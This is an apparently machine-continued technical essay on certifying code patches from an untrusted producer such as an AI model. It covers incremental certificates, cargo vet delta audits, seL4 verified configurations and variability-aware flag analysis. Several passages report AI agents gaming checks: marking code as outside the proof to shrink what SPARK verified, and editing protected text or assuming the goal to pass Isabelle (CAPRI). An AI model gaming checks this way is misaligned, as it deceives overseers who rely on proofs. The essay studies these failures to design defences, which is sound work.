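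Tracing commits adds some uncertainty. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lines a fix changes are often not the ones that caused the flaw. In one Linux example, the fix added a condition to an existing check, so `git blame` would point to whoever wrote the check, but the flaw was in a later statement that used the unchecked value. Fixes also often include unrelated edits, which would add commits unrelated to the flaw to the count.

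Majumdar read each commit, which should have removed the worst of these errors, but the average of 3.1 still depends on how developers divide their work. Przymus and colleagues found that kernel developers often squash the many patches of a feature into a single commit, and the same flaw would then count as one commit instead of several.

The dataset also covers more than dormant code. Some commits introduce untrusted input, some add a dangerous operation, and others remove a check or add entry points that lack one. Much of that code was probably live as soon as it was committed. The study is therefore good evidence that a vulnerability can be split across harmless-looking patches, which supports premises 1 and 2, but it doesn't measure how often any of those patches contain dormant code.

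### Whether the certifier needs the commit history

Majumdar draws the stronger conclusion that even a tool with perfect analysis of the whole codebase would need to keep track of earlier commits, because in all 15 cases in the dataset, the untrusted input and the dangerous operation it reaches arrived in separate commits.

This doesn't follow, because after the last contributing commit, the input, the operation and the path between them are all in the codebase. Otherwise there would be no vulnerability to exploit. A perfect analysis of that snapshot would find the path without knowing when its parts were written. In Majumdar's second test, the tools scanned a single snapshot with no history and raised relevant alerts for four vulnerabilities. Majumdar also built a tool that keeps a record across commits, and it found three of the five vulnerabilities it was tried on. But that tool also uses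 analysis that Semgrep and Bandit lack, and Majumdar doesn't report how that analysis performs on the final snapshot alone.

A larger experiment supports the case for snapshots. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers 265 real changes that had introduced or failed to remove a vulnerability in projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The reviewers received the change, its commit message and the full codebase after the change, but no earlier history. An AI judge gave credit only for a correct explanation of the flaw. The eight models each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, and together they found 91.3%.

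In one of the cases, a change to Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, made one function expect a different kind of table index. A caller outside the change still supplied the old kind. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to read the unchanged caller, but does not need to know when it was written.

The reviewers could identify which change came last, so the experiment doesn't show that they would do as well with only a snapshot. Even with the whole codebase, today's reviewers miss many flaws. The models found 69.6% of flaws whose explanation involved one file, but only 38.5% of those involving five or more. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong explanation.

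Commit history is still useful, especially for finding out afterwards which patches were responsible for a violation. Reviewers can also use it to focus on recently changed code. But if the company keeps its settings outside the codebase, even a complete commit history would not show that the export flag was on.

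## Certifying the patch or certifying the whole codebase

A complete snapshot of the code contains everything needed to find a vulnerability, so a certifier could examine the whole program whenever a patch arrives. Unlike a diff-scoped certificate, a whole-codebase certificate proves that the whole patched program keeps a stated invariant, a property that must hold after every change. One such invariant is the service's rule that no record may leave with private details still in it. A whole-codebase certificate can reuse most of the evidence for the previous version, as long as its conclusion is about the whole program.

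### The induction

Write Inv(P) for the claim that program P keeps the invariant. Let U₁, U₂ and so on be the patches in order of arrival, so that Pₙ = Pₙ₋₁ ⊕ Uₙ. The certifier needs one starting fact:

Inv(P₀)

The certificate for each patch then has to prove that the invariant survives it:

Inv(Pₙ₋₁) ⇒ Inv(Pₙ₋₁ ⊕ Uₙ)

P₀ keeps the invariant, so P₁ does too by the first certificate, P₂ does by the second, and so on for any number of patches. The argument doesn't depend on who wrote the patches or why, so it holds even if the producer is untrusted.

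A diff-scoped certificate proves some property Q(Uₙ) of the patch. Proving Q for every patch does not establish Inv(Pₙ), because Q leaves out the program that receives the patch. For example, let Q be "the patch adds no running code that sends an unredacted record". Changes A to D all satisfy Q, but P₄ still leaks.

The chain of certificates can break in practice. Somebody has to prove Inv(P₀), which may take more work than all the later steps if the codebase has grown for years without proofs. Each certificate also applies to one particular predecessor, so if the team merges another patch first, the certifier has to check again. A change that never reaches the certifier has no certificate, so if the company turns on the export flag from a dashboard, the chain ends at P₃ and proves nothing about the service now running. The certifier can close this gap by counting the settings as part of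 the program, which makes D a patch like any other.

The invariant must also stay the same, which is a problem when a legitimate new feature conflicts with it. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a component that reclaims memory a program no longer uses. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes how support for mutable references, which a program can overwrite, invalidated the collector's old invariant and meant that the proofs needed repair. After a change like this, the certifier needs a new starting fact, namely that the current version keeps the new invariant.

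### Incremental certificates

The induction step is hard to prove from Inv(Pₙ₋₁) alone, because a certifier who knows only that the old version was safe doesn't know why, and the patch may have removed the reason. The certifier therefore has to keep the evidence as well as the verdict. Albert and colleagues worked out how to do this for abstraction-carrying code, where the certificate is a summary of the program's possible behaviour.

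Their programs are logic programs, which consist of rules for predicates. A predicate plays roughly the part of a function. The consumer stores two tables. Each entry in the answer table has the form

A : CP ↦ AP

and means that whenever a call to predicate A fits the description CP, its result fits the description AP. The dependency table records which answers rely on which. An arc A : CP ⇒ B : CP′ means that the answer for A may change if the answer for B does.

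In their example, `rev` reverses a list and uses `app`, which joins two lists. The analysis tracks which variables have fully known values once a call succeeds. Its answer table has two entries, where ⊤ means that nothing is known about the arguments beforehand:

rev(X, Y) : ⊤ ↦ X ↔ Y

app(X, Y, Z) : ⊤ ↦ (X ∧ Y) ↔ Z

After `app` succeeds, both input lists are fully known exactly when the joined list is. The dependency table has an arc from `rev` to `app`, and one from each predicate to itself because both are recursive.

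When the producer sends an update, it includes only an incremental certificate, which consists of the entries in the new program's certificate that were not in the old one. The consumer's checker then takes five steps:

1. It loads the stored program and tables, and applies the update to the program.
2. It rechecks every entry in the answer table whose predicate the update changes.
3. Wherever an answer has changed, it follows the dependency table to the entries that rely on that answer and rechecks them too, until no more are affected.
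4. It removes entries that no other entry depends on, unless they describe declared entry calls.
5. It stores the new program and tables for the next update.

If the checker computes an answer that the certificate doesn't allow, it rejects the update.

One update in the paper adds two shortcuts to `app`, for first lists with one or two elements. The answers stay the same, so the incremental certificate is empty. The checker still rechecks `app` in step 2, but there is nothing to do in step 3. Another update replaces `app` with a version that joins only equal-length lists of the letter "a". Whenever `app` succeeds, all three lists are now fully known. The checker confirms this for `app`, then follows the arc back to `rev` and rechecks that too. In the process it finds a call to `app` whose first argument is already known. The stored table has no entry for such a call, so the checker validates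 it separately.

If the checker raises no error, it produces the same answer table as a full analysis of the updated program would. An incremental certificate is therefore a whole-codebase certificate sent as a difference, and it supports the induction. The consumer has to store the program and both tables. Albert and colleagues reported promising early results on certificate size, but only expected checking time to fall.

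The analysis follows calls from a declared list of entry calls, so a predicate that no entry call leads to never gets an entry. In the running example, change A adds a helper without a caller. Step 2 finds no entry to recheck, the incremental certificate is empty, and the checker accepts A. This is correct, since the service can do nothing new. Change C then adds a call to the helper inside a function that does have an entry. The checker rechecks that function, reaches the call, and has to validate the helper before continuing.

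The result depends on how the analysis treats the flag, which Albert and colleagues don't discuss. If the value comes from outside the program, a sound analysis has to allow for both settings, so it finds that an unredacted record may leave, and C fails. If the program fixes the value at "off", a precise enough analysis can ignore the call, and C passes. D then changes the line that fixes the value, the dependency table links that line to the export function, and D fails. In both cases, certification fails before any record leaks. The method misses the leak only if the analysis treats the value as fixed and somebody changes it without submitting an update.

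Step 4 helps with code that goes out of use. The checker drops an entry once nothing depends on it, so a later caller can't rely on the old approval and the code is checked again in its new surroundings. Knight Capital never rechecked the old trading code it left on its servers.

Albert and colleagues also show that deleting rules never invalidates a certificate, because a logic program with fewer rules has no new answers. The same doesn't hold for deleting lines of ordinary code. A patch that deletes the redaction step from the export function gives the function new behaviour. In their scheme, this corresponds to replacing a rule, which requires a full recheck of whatever the change affects.

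A simpler way to keep evidence up to date is to tie each claim to a hash, a short fingerprint of the code the claim is about, and drop the claim when the hash changes. *Assay* (2026) does this, and describes hashing the whole repository as "sound but useless" because every edit would invalidate every claim. Hashing less code preserves more claims, but it can miss changes that activate dormant code. "Nothing calls the helper" is a claim about all the code outside the helper, so a hash of the helper's own text would stay the same when C adds a caller. Incremental certificates avoid this problem because the checker finds the new call when it checks the caller.

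### Delta audits in cargo vet

Many organisations rely on human auditors for this work. cargo vet, a Mozilla tool for projects in the Rust language, checks that somebody trusted has audited each outside package, or crate, that a project uses. An auditor can certify a complete version of a crate or a delta, the difference between two versions. Mozilla's *cargo vet* states the induction step nearly explicitly. If the first version was vetted, developers who inspect the difference can record the second as vetted too. Mozilla's *First-Party Code* describes a full chain for code taken from a git repository, with an audit of a published version followed by delta audits up to the exact commit in use.

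Reviewing only the changes can save a lot of reading. A sample report in Mozilla's *Performing Audits* lists 10 lines to review for a small update to one crate and 2,033 lines for a full audit of another.

But the rules don't let the auditor stop at those 10 lines. Mozilla's *Audit Entries* requires that the properties are "actually preserved", not just that the diff doesn't obviously violate them, and makes the auditor responsible for reading as much of the base version as that takes. An auditor of change C would have to follow the call into the helper and find out where the service can connect. The delta audit would then amount to a whole-codebase certificate. If the auditor reads only the diff, the entry in the audit file looks the same, because it contains the two versions, the criteria, usually the auditor's name, and optional notes. A certifier who doesn't trust the auditor, for instance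 because the auditor is another AI model, can't tell from the entry whether the auditor read beyond the diff.

Under Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria*, a "safe-to-deploy" crate must not introduce a serious vulnerability into production software that handles untrusted input. Auditors may skip much of the ordinary logic, but they must understand all the "unsafe" blocks (where Rust relaxes its memory checks) and the use of powerful operations such as file access. These parts must be safe for any reasonable usage of the crate, so a dangerous function can't pass merely because nobody calls it yet. The word "reasonable" does leave room for judgement. Mozilla's tool also turns on all optional features by default when it works out which crates a project depends on, so a crate behind a disabled feature is still included.

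The weak point is the assumption that the first version, P₀, is safe. According to Mozilla's *How it Works*, auditors can certify a delta even when the base version is on a list of exemptions, meaning that nobody has audited it. Mozilla argues that this still protects against future attacks, and it does make it harder to slip in something new. But the chain then proves only that Pₙ is safe if P₀ was. If P₀ already broke the rule, "if the old version is safe, so is the new one" is true of any patch. Dormant code in the exempted version can also go unread until a later delta calls it, and then noticing it depends on whether the auditor follows the call.

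### Which change each certificate rejects

How early a whole-codebase certificate stops the leak depends on which circumstances it covers. Extend the earlier notation so that Safe(P, s, G) means that no execution of P under settings s and permissions G breaks the policy. Let K stand for extra calls to functions that P already contains. The certifier can then demand any of these, each stronger than the one before:

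Safe(P, s, G) for the current s and G

Safe(P, s, G) for every s, with the current G

Safe(P ⊕ K, s, G) for every s and K, with the current G

Safe(P ⊕ K, s, G) for every s, K and G

| What the certificate covers | First change it rejects | Harmless work it may also refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The diff alone | none | none |
| The whole codebase as currently set up | D, if anyone submits it | only safe code that the analysis can't prove safe |
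| The same, under every flag setting | C | a half-finished feature that stays off until somebody adds the redaction |
| The same, with any possible caller | B | a wider address list in a service whose existing callers all redact |
| The same, with any possible permission | A | a helper that only ever moves records between internal databases |

The entry for B assumes that the helper could reach only internal addresses before B was added. If the approved list already included a payment firm that could receive the record, a check that covers any possible caller would reject A.

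Taken literally, the last two demands would rule out almost any useful program, including P₀. A service needs some function that reads a customer record and another that sends data over the network, and a new caller could connect them. The certifier therefore has to give such functions contracts and consider only callers that meet them. The helper in A fails because it has no contract. If it had one that allowed only internal databases, the certifier would reject nothing until C.

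Rejecting the leak early has practical advantages. A's author can add a contract in a few minutes while the work is fresh, whereas D arrives when the export feature is due to launch and everybody wants it to pass. A certifier who waits for D also has only one chance to catch the leak. But every extra circumstance the certificate covers makes the proof harder and blocks more honest work. Most half-finished features behind flags never leak anything, because somebody finishes them first.

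The certifier can treat settings as fixed only if every change to them needs approval, and the same rule applies to callers and permissions. If the flag file is in the codebase and every edit to it needs a certificate, the certifier can check only the current settings and wait for D. A library whose users write their own code needs a certificate that covers any caller, and a program whose operators grant network access separately needs one that covers any permission they could grant. Covering more than this gives earlier warnings but isn't necessary for the induction.

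### The cost of proving a whole program

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) provides the best evidence that the proofs for whole-codebase certificates are becoming affordable. Until recently, their cost was the obvious objection to such certificates. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, using Claude Code agents to write the proofs. The project took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines for Rocq, a program that checks proofs. It cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented computers.

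The main theorem covers the compiled kernel running on several processors at once, with interrupts at any moment and power cuts. It also covers unverified user programs, because the proof covers every instruction such a program could execute and shows that the kernel's invariants still hold. The theorem is a working example of a certificate that holds for any possible caller at the boundary between the kernel and its users.

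For patches, the effort needed for later changes matters more. The proofs are about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so even a small edit moves addresses and breaks many proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel source 26 times during the project and could measure 25 of the updates. The median update, a typical step in the induction, took 35 minutes of agent time and two human prompts, whereas the starting fact took months. The longest update took 12.2 hours because a new check in the source changed the specification as well as the addresses. Together, the 25 updates used 1.8% of the project's agent time. Checking the whole development takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

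These figures don't transfer easily to larger software. About 725,000 lines of the development concern the xv6 kernel itself, or roughly 109 for each line of the kernel. At that ratio, a service with a million lines of code would need more than 100 million lines of proof. The ratio could be far lower for a narrower invariant or for proofs about source code, and an agent has since ported the development to another proof language at about half the length. The project also depended on two experts, who wrote 6,058 prompts. They found the agents effective at proofs but poor at devising the abstractions that kept those proofs manageable. Several times, an agent worked for days without converging until the experts stopped it and set a more precise goal.

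One of the bugs they found shows why separate proofs are not enough. Two parts of xv6 write to the serial port, which carries the console's text. One prints the kernel's messages and the other prints the output of user programs. Each checked that the port's buffer had room before writing, and each part's proof succeeded. When the researchers combined the proofs, the overall theorem failed because both proofs assumed sole control of the port. If both parts wrote at once, they could overflow the buffer. Separate certificates for the two parts would have been valid without revealing this bug.

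To complete the proof, the researchers also had to give up some useful code. xv6 is a teaching kernel, so it included debugging features that work even after a student's mistake has frozen it. One listed the running processes when the user pressed Control-P, and it skipped the usual locks so that it could never get stuck. That made it unsafe in a working kernel, so the researchers removed it. They also made the kernel's message-printing function take a lock. A keystroke could trigger the Control-P feature, so it was not dormant, but removing it is the kind of loss described in the table's last column.

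Some of the deleted code really was dormant. The function that starts a new program checked that it had not received too many arguments, but its only caller had already made that check, so the inner check could never fail. The inner check also allowed one argument too many, an error nobody could have found by watching the kernel run. If a later patch adds a caller that doesn't make the check, the proof for the new kernel must cover that call, so the deletion is safe as long as somebody reruns the proof after each patch.

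Agents have more trouble with other whole programs. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated 43 real software projects into the proof language Lean and wrote 2,705 specifications for them. Coding agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove every specification. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The number of completed projects is the relevant figure for a certifier, because a violation needs only one unproved property.

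The unproved specifications tended to cluster around a few shared invariants that the agent had failed to discover. The hardest specifications required an output to account for all relevant inputs, and 47.1% of attempts at them failed. The number of modules involved made little difference. In five cases an agent made its task easier by replacing a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. This is legitimate, but it shows that requiring proofs can affect the code. Newer models would probably do better.

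Vero tests agents on building a verified project from scratch, and Ye and colleagues leave the maintenance of existing proofs to future work. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) includes a small experiment on maintenance, in which GPT-6 Astra had to prove updated versions of short Python functions, with three attempts each. It succeeded in 14 of 24 trials when it could see the old proofs and in 10 of 24 when it could not. The difference came from a single component and disappeared once both groups had the same information about a text-matching library, so the experiment does not clearly show that old proofs help. The tool could not handle any of the four trials based on changes from real project histories. The 26 updates to xv6 are encouraging, but they come from one small codebase maintained by the people who had designed its proofs.

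### Properties that nobody specified

A whole-codebase certificate proves only the invariant that someone wrote down. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project, separate from Philipp's zero-trust system, in which AI agents wrote about 78,000 lines of security software in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof. The prover confirmed all 49,280 proof obligations, the individual facts it had to establish. Philipp estimates that the project needed 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable work by hand, but this figure rests on one comparison with a junior developer's estimated six weeks.

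The software had serious faults even though every obligation passed. An agent implementing SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, swapped two inputs in the formula for the encryption keys. The connection opened normally, but the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. For most of the collection, including SSH, the proofs covered only the absence of run-time errors such as overflows. Nobody had specified the order of the inputs, so no obligation covered it.

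Another fault resembles code behind a flag. An agent's version of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme with several parameter sets, always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest set. The proofs passed, as did the standard tests for the smallest set. Only the tests for the larger sets exposed the fault. A certificate covering every setting would have helped only if somebody had also specified the correct output.

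The agents also found a way to shrink the codebase that the prover examined. After Philipp banned them from using assumptions to silence failed obligations, they began marking code as outside the proof. He couldn't ban this outright, because some code, such as network handling, has to stay outside. That is a risk for the customer-record service, since records leave through the network code. A certifier should require separate approval for any increase in the excluded code.

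The xv6 proof has limits of the same sort. It covers what the system may do, but not whether the system keeps making progress. It also doesn't establish that one process can't leak data to another, so a privacy policy like the one in the running example would need a further theorem. The theorem about console output is conditional. If a user overwrites the command shell with other text, the theorem no longer covers console output, though the kernel's invariants are still guaranteed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich included a marker in the proof that switches on permanently once the input departs from what the theorem allows, so an operator can tell which actions void which guarantees.

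Someone still has to read the theorem, which for the console theorem means reading about 4,600 lines of the project's own definitions, not much less than the kernel's 6,657 lines, as well as the existing model of the processor. Skipping this reading is risky. Late in the project, an agent mentioned that the theorem about surviving crashes was empty because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. The agents had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

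### Keeping the patch away from the invariant

The induction fails if a patch can weaken the invariant that it is supposed to preserve, and a check of the resulting program may not reveal this. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRI*, studied the problem with Isabelle, another proof checker. They gave a language model 12 broken proofs to repair, in 180 runs under various conditions. For each task a machine-readable contract listed what the model was allowed to edit. With R for the original files, R′ for the result and C for the contract (not the earlier change C), the rule was

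Accept(R, R′, C) = Build(R′) ∧ Conforms(R, R′, C)

Build(R′) means that Isabelle accepts the result. Conforms means that everything outside the permitted region is byte-for-byte identical and that the patch uses no forbidden commands, such as the one that accepts a theorem without proof.

Isabelle accepted the final result in 144 runs, but in six of these the model had changed protected text. In one, it added as an assumption the conclusion it was meant to prove. In the other five, it deleted neighbouring text that the contract protected. Isabelle was right to accept all six, since each was a valid set of proofs. As Woodcock and colleagues point out, a successful build is a property of one version, so it can't show whether the change from the previous version was permitted.

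A diff check is the right tool for detecting whether a patch touched the policy, because the answer depends only on the diff. A certifier can use one to protect the policy, the contracts and the checker's configuration, and use a whole-codebase check for the rest. Restricting what the model could edit reduced the number of valid repairs only slightly. When the model could return only the body of the proof, it produced 29 valid repairs in 36 runs and no violations. With access to the whole file, it produced 31 valid repairs and three violations. The benchmark is small and uses proofs that the researchers maintain, so the rate of violations may be quite different elsewhere.

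The byte-for-byte rule has two weaknesses. It rejects harmless reformatting, and it can miss indirect changes if the contract protects too little. Suppose the service's policy refers to a list of private fields stored in another file. A patch that shortens the list weakens the policy without changing its text. *Choir* (2026), which lets unknown users running unknown models contribute mathematical proofs, traces each protected statement through every definition it depends on. It also rebuilds each submission from source and rejects new axioms. *ProofPatch* (2026) addresses the rejection of harmless changes. When a patch rewrites a definition, its gate keeps earlier human reviews if Lean can confirm that the old and new versions are equal by definition, so people don't have to review everything again after a cosmetic change.

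None of these restrictions would stop change D. A contract might allow the product team to edit only the flag file, which is all D does. The certifier has to catch D by checking what the service does once the flag is on.

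## Certifying every setting of the flags in advance

When change C arrives, the export flag and the code behind it are both in the codebase, so the certifier can check both positions of the flag without waiting for change D. A certificate for "off" alone does not cover "on". For example, seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, and its developers publish a list of the settings that the proofs cover.

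### The settings that seL4's proofs cover

Anyone who builds seL4 first picks a processor, a circuit board and a long list of options. A preprocessor then deletes the code for options that are off and replaces named constants with numbers. Klein (2025), in *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms*, explains that the proofs are about the preprocessed source, so different options give the prover a different program. For example, the source compares an interrupt number with a constant called maxIRQ, which is replaced by 187 in the program given to the prover. A proof that relies on 187 may fail for a board with a different number, and no proof covers code that the preprocessor has deleted.

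seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists the combinations that have proofs, and some have more than others. For the Sabre Lite, a 32-bit Arm board, the proofs show that the C code meets its specification, that programs can't change or learn one another's data without permission, and that the compiled kernel matches the C code. For 64-bit x86 processors, only the first of these proofs exists, and it leaves out the fast path, an optimised route for messages between programs.

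The proofs for every listed configuration leave out the address translation that limits which memory a device can reach, the debugging and profiling interfaces, and kernel start-up. Support for VT-x, Intel's virtual-machine hardware, is also unverified. The developers are closing other gaps. In 2026 they finished the correctness proof of MCS, a set of real-time scheduling features, for RISC-V processors. A confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm has also been announced on seL4's news page. The MCS proof for 64-bit Arm was still in progress in July.

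Some of the kernel's worst recent flaws were in unverified settings. The July release notes from seL4 (2026) describe one that let an attacker run arbitrary code inside the kernel. It affected three major versions, but only in builds with VT-x and 64-bit guest systems enabled. VT-x support is off by default, so a team could have introduced the flaw by changing build options without making any published proof false. Another VT-x flaw, present from version 4.0.0 to 13.0.0, could crash the kernel (seL4, 2025). A third flaw caused crashes only when virtual-machine support and multiple processor cores were both enabled on Arm. seL4 (2024) describes that combination as unverified and not thoroughly tested, but "generally assumed to be working".

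A verified configuration can still fail if an assumption behind its proof is wrong. The July release also fixed a crash in verified 32-bit Arm kernels, which the proofs had not ruled out because they assumed that certain operations on the processor's cache were safe.

In 2024 seL4's developers counted 18 of 32 configurations as verified. A year later, Klein reported that every Arm platform had verification support. He writes proofs that don't depend on the exact settings. For a numeric setting such as 187, the source calls a small function that returns the number, and the proof uses only stated properties of the result. For a yes-or-no option, the source uses an ordinary "if" statement instead of having the preprocessor delete the unused code. The proof then considers both cases, and the compiler produces the same machine code as before.

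Klein puts the number of possible kernels at 1,099,511,627,776, the number that 40 independent yes-or-no options would give, and thinks verifying them all looks achievable. This forecast is plausible because one proof can cover both values of an option, so the number of proofs need not double with each new option.

### Attaching a condition to each fact

A service with 20 on/off flags has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations. Checking them one by one, at a minute each, would take about two years, and the next patch would make the results out of date. Family-based analysis, also called variability-aware analysis, checks them all together by labeling each fact with the condition on the flags under which it holds. It comes from research on software product lines, which are families of related programs built from one codebase.

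*Variability-Aware Datalog* (Shahin and Chechik, 2019) builds this into an engine for Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. When a rule combines several facts, the new fact holds only where all their conditions hold, so the engine joins the conditions with "and". If it can derive the same fact in two ways, it joins the two conditions with "or". It drops any fact whose condition no valid configuration can meet.

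For the customer-record service after change C, the analysis would work with these facts:

| Fact | Condition |
|---|---|
| A user's request can reach the export function | always |
| The export function calls the helper | export |
| The helper sends a record without redacting it | always |
| The service may connect to any outside address | always |

From these it derives "an unredacted record reaches the network", with the condition

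always ∧ export ∧ always ∧ always = export

The leak therefore happens exactly when the export flag is on. At least one setting has the flag on, so the certifier rejects C before anybody turns it on. Changes A and B pass because the second fact doesn't exist until C adds the call.

Conditions can also build up along a path through the program. Bodden, Tolêdo and colleagues (2013), in *SPLLIFT*, give the example of a program that stores a secret in a variable x and later prints another variable, y. If flag f is on, the program overwrites x with zero. If g is on, it passes x to a function and stores the result in y. If h is on, that function returns zero whatever it receives. The secret stays in x only if f is off, reaches y only if g is on, and survives the function only if h is off, so the program prints it when

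¬f ∧ g ∧ ¬h

One pass through the code finds this, where the older method would analyse eight separate programs.

The same pass also computes the condition under which each statement can run, so the certifier can see why a piece of code is dormant. A statement marked "export" is dormant whenever that flag is off, and a statement the analysis never reaches is dormant under every setting. In Lampiro, one of the programs that Bodden and colleagues tested, only 2 of the 20 features appeared in code that the analysis could reach from its starting points. For the code behind the other 18, a certificate for every setting shows only that nothing can run it yet.

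### Measured cost

Bodden and colleagues ran three standard analyses on four Java product lines to compare their method with checking one configuration at a time. Each range below covers the three analyses.

| Program | Valid configurations | All together | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lampiro | 4 | 4 seconds to 1.4 minutes | 13 seconds to 3.5 minutes |
| MM08 | 26 | 3 seconds to 2.2 minutes | 2 to 28 minutes |
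| GPL | 1,872 | 42 seconds to 8.8 minutes | 9 hours to days |
| BerkeleyDB | unknown | 24 seconds to 12 minutes | years |

The "days" and "years" are rough estimates, because the researchers stopped each run after ten hours. They also timed each run only once, although times varied a good deal. But they gave the older method an advantage by letting it read the code and work out the calls once instead of for every configuration. Across the four programs, the gain depended on the number of configurations, and the older method is perfectly usable when there are only four configurations.

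*Lifting Datalog-Based Analyses to Software Product Lines* (2019) reports that BerkeleyDB, a database library, has 8,759,844,864 valid configurations. Shahin and Chechik's quickest analysis took roughly 11 seconds for the whole codebase. At 11 seconds per configuration, checking them all in turn would take about 3,000 years.

A certifier will probably care more about how the method compares with checking only the current settings. In tests by Bodden and colleagues, analysing every configuration took at most about two and a half times as long as analysing a single average one. Shahin and Chechik found a smaller difference when they ran three analyses on facts from five Java programs, with and without the flag conditions. One was a taint analysis, which tracks where data from a given source can go, as a privacy policy requires. The conditions added at most 7% to the running time and about 34%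 to the storage.

These programs are small by industrial standards. Shahin, Hackman and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Declarative Analysis to Software Product Line Models*, tried the approach on six vehicle controllers from General Motors. Each had 730,000 to 1.1 million lines of C, excluding header files, and roughly 400 to 900 features. The analysis looked for places where an assignment in one component could affect whether another component calls a function. Deriving the results took 6 to 20 seconds, 5% to 59% longer than the same analysis without the conditions. These times exclude extracting the facts from the code, which another tool did beforehand.

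The extra time did not grow with the number of features. Fewer than 1% of the extracted facts depended on a feature, and many features always appeared together, so each controller produced fewer distinct conditions than it had features. The customer-record service might well have the same pattern, with most of its code not depending on the flags. But the study measured speed and did not test whether the interactions it found were real faults.

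Some programs will be much harder to analyse. In *Variability Abstractions*, Dimovski, Brabrand and Wasowski (2015) point out that in the worst case analysis time still grows exponentially with the number of features, so old flags that nobody removes can slow it down. One of their remedies is to merge configurations and keep every behaviour that any of them allows. This can produce false alarms, but it can't hide a leak that the full analysis would find. Another is to analyse only some of the configurations, in which case the certificate covers only those. If the producer is untrusted, the certifier should also set a time limit and reject any patch whose analysis doesn't finish. Otherwise, a patch with complex enough conditions could force the certifier to either wait indefinitely or approve it unchecked.

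### Remote flags, numbers, text and dependencies

Product-line researchers generally assume that a configuration stays fixed while the program runs. This assumption fits General Motors, which sets the values when it manufactures a vehicle. But many online services fetch the current value of a flag from a remote service, so the flag can change during a request.

This can make the analysis miss a leak. Suppose one function redacts a record if the export flag is on, and a later function sends the record outside the company if the flag is on. With a fixed flag, either both steps happen or neither does, and the policy holds. But if somebody turns the flag on between the two steps, the service skips the redaction and then sends the record. The analysis gives this path the condition

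¬export ∧ export

and discards it as impossible. The service can prevent the problem by reading each flag once at the start of a request and using that value throughout. If it doesn't, the analysis has to treat every reading as a separate unknown, which is safe but causes more false alarms.

The engine in the General Motors study could handle only on/off features, but the company's code also compared settings with several possible values. Shahin and colleagues turned each comparison, such as "x is less than 2", into its own on/off condition. Unless further rules connect these conditions, the analysis will include impossible cases, such as a number that is less than 2 but not less than 3. This again produces false alarms but no missed leaks.

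The same trick works for some text settings. If the configuration contains the address to which the service exports records, the certifier can use the condition "the address is internal". The leak then happens when

export ∧ ¬internal

Someone still has to check that the real address is internal. A setting that names a plug-in is harder because SPLLIFT ignores calls to code that a program finds by name. A certifier who relied on SPLLIFT could therefore approve a plug-in that the analysis had never examined. The certifier could require a fixed list of permitted names and have the analysis treat every plug-in on the list as callable.

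A dependency update can also change what a setting does without anyone editing it. seL4 16.0.0 changed the default to off for an option that affects how virtual machines use certain registers on 32-bit Arm processors. According to the upgrade notes, users who need the option must turn it on themselves. A team that had relied on the default would get a different kernel after upgrading. A certificate for both values would cover the new default if it also covered the rest of the upgrade.

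Certifying every flag setting in advance would not cover a library update that keeps a setting's name but changes its meaning. Suppose a "redact" setting removes names and addresses in one version but only names in the next. The flags and their conditions look the same, but a fact the certificate relied on is now false. The certificate therefore has to specify the exact version of each library, and the certifier has to treat an update as a patch.

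### Forbidden combinations

Checking every setting can block honest work because of a combination that nobody will ever use. Suppose change C came with a second flag, "redact", which makes the helper remove private details before it sends a record. The leak would then have the condition

export ∧ ¬redact

The team does not intend to export unredacted records, but the certifier would still reject C. The team could reasonably object that the certifier is protecting customers from a configuration that will never exist.

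The team can answer the problem by declaring the combination forbidden. Product-line researchers call a set of such rules a feature model. Here the rule is that export requires redaction, and adding it to the leak's condition gives

(export ∧ ¬redact) ∧ (export ⇒ redact) = false

No permitted setting causes the leak, so C passes. Bodden and colleagues found that accounting for such rules usually made little difference to the running time. But even with the rules, checking configurations one at a time is impractical. BerkeleyDB's rules exclude about 99.8% of the combinations of its 42 features, which still leaves more than eight billion.

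Write M(s) for "setting s obeys the declared rules". The certificate now establishes

M(s) ⇒ Safe(P, s), for every s

The certificate covers only settings that follow the declared rules, so the company has to make all other settings impossible. If an operator can still turn "redact" off from a dashboard while exports are running, data can still leak in a way the certificate doesn't cover.

seL4 enforces some of its bans when somebody builds the kernel. One option adds a system call that lets users run their own code in kernel mode, which is useful for measuring performance and disastrous for security. seL4's configuration guide explains that a setting called KernelVerificationBuild blocks this option and others that would undermine the proofs. The guide also warns that turning on KernelVerificationBuild does not by itself give the user a verified kernel. It excludes certain bad choices, but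 the remaining choices may still form a combination that nobody has verified.

If flags can change while a service runs, the system that stores them must reject any edit that breaks a rule, even in an emergency. Edits must also happen in the right order. When the export feature launches, "redact" must be on at every server before "export" is on at any of them, and when the team withdraws the feature, "export" must go off first. Putting the rule in the service's own code is more robust, so that the export function sends nothing unless redaction is on. The analysis can then confirm that the leak is impossible under every setting, and the certifier no longer depends on the flag store for this rule.

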